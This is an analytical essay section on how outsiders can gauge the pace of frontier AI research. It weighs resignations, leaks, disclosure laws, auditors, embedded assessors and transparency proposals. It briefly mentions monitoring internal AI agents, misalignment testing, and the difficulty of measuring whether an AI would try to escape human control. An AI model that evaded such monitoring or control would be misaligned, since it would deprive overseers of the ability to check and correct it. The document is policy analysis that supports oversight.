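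A resignation is costly for the person who resigns, so it is good evidence that they mean what they say. It is weaker evidence that they are right, and the size of the company matters. Suppose that a lab has 1,000 employees, and that each has a 0.3% chance of resigning in public protest this year if research is dangerously fast and a 0.1% chance if it is not. The chance of at least one such resignation is

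$$1 - 0.997^{1000} \approx 95\% \qquad \text{or} \qquad 1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

The likelihood ratio is only 1.5, which moves even odds to 60%, even though each employee was three times as likely to leave. Several resignations in the same year would be much stronger evidence, unless the employees had persuaded one another.

Unnamed leaks are harder to judge because readers don't know who is speaking or why. The employees who described Orion in 2024 had used it, and they were right about how it compared with earlier models. Leaks of disappointing results also go against the company's interest, although a source may have a grudge, and reporters prefer a surprising story. The number of independent sources matters a lot. One statement with a likelihood ratio of 4 would move even odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. A second independent statement of the same strength would move them to 16 to 1, or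 94%, but if the second source only heard the news from the first, the probability should stay at 80%. Lambert's point about culture matters for the same reason, since a hundred worried employees who have all seen the same demonstration may add little to what one of them could have told the public.

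## What labs must disclose and what has been proposed

Outsiders could learn much more from a lab's silence if every lab had to publish the same measures of progress on a fixed schedule. As of December 2026, no law required this. Bengio and colleagues found in February that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law. Those laws are meant to prevent catastrophes, and most of what they require labs to disclose about internal models goes to officials.

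### Rules on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53 passed in September 2025. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* calls it "relatively light touch transparency legislation". New York's RAISE Act closely resembles SB 53, and both laws place their main duties on companies with more than \$500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over $10^{26}$ operations. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to comply with the AI Act.

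| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | In use since August 2025; the EU gained powers to enforce the underlying law a year later |
| What labs report about internal use | Summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk | Much the same | How they have used a model and expect to use it, including in developing other models |
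| Who receives it | California's Office of Emergency Services | State officials | The EU's AI Office |
| When | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the lab chooses | Every three months | Before the model goes on the EU market, with later updates |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

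The public gets much less. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report on that model. A model that stays inside the company needs no such report. Labs may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. The quarterly summaries are exempt from California's public-records law, and New York's summaries are also confidential. The EU code calls for a public summary only where it would help people assess or reduce a serious risk.

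Officials would not necessarily learn how fast a lab is progressing either. In their April 2026 paper on internal deployments, Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies which facts about internal models a lab must give. A lab can truthfully report a low risk of catastrophe while its research is speeding up. METR judged that this was true of Anthropic in July 2026, so an official who received only the conclusion about risk would have missed the acceleration.

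The threshold of $10^{26}$ operations may also leave out important models. It counts RL as well as pretraining, yet most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it. SB 53's quarterly summaries cover only models above the threshold. Anthropic described smaller internal models in its August risk report, though the law did not require it to. The EU presumes that models pose systemic risk from $10^{25}$ operations, so its rules probably still cover most of these smaller models.

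SB 53 also protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. This meets part of what the signatories of the 2024 open letter wanted, but the protection would not cover someone who told a reporter that an expensive training run had failed, because a disappointing model is not a catastrophic danger.

A federal law could replace the state rules. A draft bill by Anthropic leaked in the autumn of 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the bill was not clearly better than no bill at all, because it would have overridden so much state law.

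### What investors are entitled to know

Securities law, which is meant to protect investors, has produced one of the most direct statements about the pace of AI research. Anthropic filed its S-1 on October 26, 2026, with nearly 100 pages on the risks of buying its shares, according to *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026). In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

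Everyone could read that statement at once, five days after METR's report. Securities law is also more likely than an AI safety law to reveal a slowdown, since investors would care a great deal if a company's next model were failing. But it covers only companies that sell shares to the public and leaves them a lot of room to decide what is important enough to disclose.

### Auditors and embedded assessors

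In September 2026 several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic cited the pledge when it announced METR's employee-like access, and said it was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. On December 3 the White House said six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, so the companies have to choose auditors before those standards exist. If the auditors report only to the companies or the government, their work will not settle any public argument about a plateau.

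On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with its four embedded assessors, which it presented as its way of complying with the Accord. The assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise of employee-level access.

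Delays matter especially for evidence about pace. A statement that progress has sped up may be out of date after three months, while a description of a security flaw would still be useful. The delay in outside reports has varied a lot. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI up to March 16 and came out nine weeks later, on May 19. Anthropic's staff had begun using Mythos Preview during the assessment period, but Anthropic announced the model six weeks before the report. In November, METR published its findings on Anthropic's research a week after its team left.

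METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is more promising than assessing one model when it goes public. METR was discussing misalignment, but the argument also applies to the pace of progress, because a regular assessment can include models that the company never sells. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access and detailed public reports at least every quarter. They want assessors to cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls on those agents, and alignment. A lab could be assessed in all three areas without disclosing whether its latest training run had gone to plan.

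Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests a format in which the developer makes specific safety claims, the evaluator tries to verify or falsify them, and the results become public. If a lab also had to claim that its models were improving no faster than a stated rate, an evaluator could check that claim in the same way. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

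### What Charnock and colleagues want labs to publish

The April paper by Charnock and colleagues contains the most detailed proposal for public reporting on internal models. It covers any model that a lab uses for sensitive work such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. The proposed questions fall into four groups:

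| Category | Examples of what labs would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to released ones, how they score on tests of AI research and programming, and what share of internal computing use they account for |
| Usage | Which tasks they do, how long they run without human steering, and how much of the training pipeline's changes a human expert reviews |
| Safety mitigations | How the lab monitors them, how it has tested its safeguards, and how they score on tests of misalignment |
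| Governance | Which uses the lab forbids, who has access, and how it responds to worrying behaviour |

A lab would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of internal models changed significantly. It would publish a summary and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders.

The second trigger matters more than the first. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 42 days after staff began using it. Under a fixed 90-day schedule, the next report would come an average of 45 days after staff began using a new model, so the public would typically not have learned about Mythos Preview any sooner. A report prompted by the change could have come out in late February or March. But labs would decide what counts as significant, and the paper acknowledges that frequent changes might lead them to rush their reports or make mistakes.

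Quarterly scores would also be slow to reveal a slowdown. In the second section's hypothetical index, it would take about a year of quarterly scores to detect that progress had halved, only slightly less time than with scores from a new model every four months. The main benefit would be that the year starts when a model is ready inside the lab rather than when customers get it. For a model of Mythos Preview's class, that would have been 15 weeks earlier.

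The paper also prioritizes four disclosures because they offer large benefits with little burden on the labs. Three are about safeguards and oversight. The fourth, how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones, is the only one that bears directly on progress, and labs would need to describe the difference only broadly. Charnock and colleagues considered asking for the time horizons of the tasks that internal models do, but gave this a lower priority, though those figures would have been among the most useful for detecting a plateau in real work. Their choice makes sense for a paper about safety, but a lab could follow these priorities closely and still leave outsiders unsure how fast it is progressing.

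### METR, Naam and Piper

METR has argued for more openness about unreleased models since at least January 2025. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, which METR published that month, accepts that labs can't share everything, because transparency sometimes weakens security. It asks them to disclose dangerous capabilities, protect whistleblowers much better and explain how they will decide whether to scale up. In March 2025 METR advised the US government to measure how far leading developers had automated their research, and to prepare to require reports of training runs above a certain size.

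Measuring automation would have directly addressed the question of acceleration. Anthropic's index of AI-led work starts in February 2026. A government series that began in the spring of 2025 would have covered several months before the speed-up, giving officials a baseline. Any benefit to the public would have depended on what the government released.

METR's proposal for better informing the public focuses on the risk of losing control of AI. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR wants developers to share more about how they train models and what their internal models can do. Developers could give the most sensitive information only to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. In late 2024, such training information could have shown whether Orion's loss matched the forecast. If only those groups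 had received it, everyone else would still have had to trust someone's summary.

Naam wants the data themselves to be public. He calls transparency the most foundational safety policy in AI and argues for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to publish what the public needs to judge progress independently. In his view, OpenAI has set the standard, Google is beginning to follow, and Anthropic should be next. OpenAI's November figures were fairly timely, giving October's success rates within weeks. A lab in a voluntary race can stop publishing when its results turn bad, though regular publication would at least make the gap obvious.

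The journalist Kelsey Piper has called for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz endorsed the idea after METR published its redacted report. Some members of Congress had already asked Anthropic for information about its security incidents and complained that the company was unwilling to provide it. A congressional subpoena is much stronger than a letter because it orders a company to produce documents or testify, and the company can't refuse simply because the documents contain trade secrets.

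A subpoena is better suited to checking a public claim than to giving early warning of a change. In November 2026, one could have given Congress the evidence behind METR's conclusion, and a committee could then have decided what to publish. But it would have come about a year after Anthropic's progress began to accelerate. Lawmakers also have to know what to ask for, and they would hardly have investigated a disappointing chatbot in 2024.

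### Making labs release the models

Other proposals would let outsiders test the models. In late 2026 Dario Amodei suggested a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a lab could not use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require the model to be publicly available for at least 90 days before it can help build its successor.

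Brinton's post *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D* proposes a similar rule that would let labs use only publicly released models in their own research. Using METR's chart, Brinton calculated that Anthropic's internal models were on average about five AECI points ahead of its public ones between late February and late September 2026. That is a lead of about four and a half months at the company's older pace of progress, or a little over two months at the faster pace METR estimated.

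Either rule would make public test scores a much better guide to what AI can contribute to a lab's research. Outsiders could run the tests themselves instead of trusting the lab's figures. The rules would not reveal how much a model cost to train or whether its loss met the forecast, so a plateau in pretraining could stay hidden. In early 2026, they would also have forced Anthropic to choose between releasing a model that could break into major software and doing without it in research.

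The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, which Cotra (2026) describes in *Total research transparency would be nice*, proposes the most disclosure. The United States and China would regulate frontier AI together, and everyone could see roughly anything that any AI researcher could, including training code and scaling curves. Anyone could also run any experiment that a lab's researchers could. Outsiders would then know about a failed training run as soon as the lab's other staff did. But the plan depends on an arms-control agreement between rivals, and without one it would give every competitor the best methods.

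### Secrets, rivals and targets

Labs keep their evidence private mainly because of competition. Charnock and colleagues accept that a report on internal models could reveal a new pretraining run to competitors well before release. It could also start a race, because a company that sees a rival moving computing power into automated research may do the same. They suggest publishing normalised or high-level figures and giving the details to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements.

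A single normalised figure might be enough to reveal a plateau in pretraining. The lab in the earlier scaling example, whose tenfold increase in computing power produced the improvement expected from a 2.4-fold increase, could publish the ratio, 24%, without giving the loss, the size of the run or the methods. A run that went to plan would score 100%. The lab could inflate its score by making a pessimistic forecast, so it would have to lodge the forecast with an outside assessor before training began. Competitors would still learn that the run had gone badly, but they wouldn't learn how to do better.

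Publishing late also protects secrets, but the delay has to be short. If OpenAI had published its losses a year late, the newest figures available in November 2024 would have been from November 2023, too old to be of use in the argument over Orion. The steep fall of early 2026 would not have become public until early 2027. With a three-month delay, a loss measured when Orion finished its first round of training in September 2024 would have come out in December, two months before customers could try the model.

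Combining several companies' figures would hide what each lab was doing, including a stall at any one of them. If six labs each gained 14 points a year and one stopped improving, the average gain would fall only to 11.7 points, a smaller change than the noise in a year of scores could produce. An average also treats all labs alike, whereas the frontier depends on whichever lab is ahead.

Outside assessors can see the secret figures and publish a conclusion, as METR did for Anthropic. But Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that auditing works when there are standard claims to verify, and that AI companies do not yet make such claims about risk. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, so an auditor's verdict rests on judgement that readers can't examine. This objection is weaker for the pace of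 progress, where at least some measures are standard. But METR's estimates for Anthropic varied widely with its assumptions, and other researchers can test those assumptions only if they have the scores.

Labs could manipulate test scores as well as the reported loss that Kaplan warned about, because they can train for a test they know they must report. The best models may also be close to the highest achievable scores on the two benchmarks the April paper suggests, so scores could level off while progress continued. An assessor could keep a private set of tasks and replace some each year, retaining enough old ones to compare results between years. Labs would find it harder to prepare for these tasks, but outsiders would have to trust the assessor's choice of them.

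METR raised the concern that a company that must publish whatever it finds may prefer not to look. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping some reviews confidential so that companies are more willing to take part. That would help a regulator who wants candid answers, but not the public. A rule specifying which tests a lab must run, and when, would be more useful here, because the lab couldn't avoid a bad result by skipping the test.
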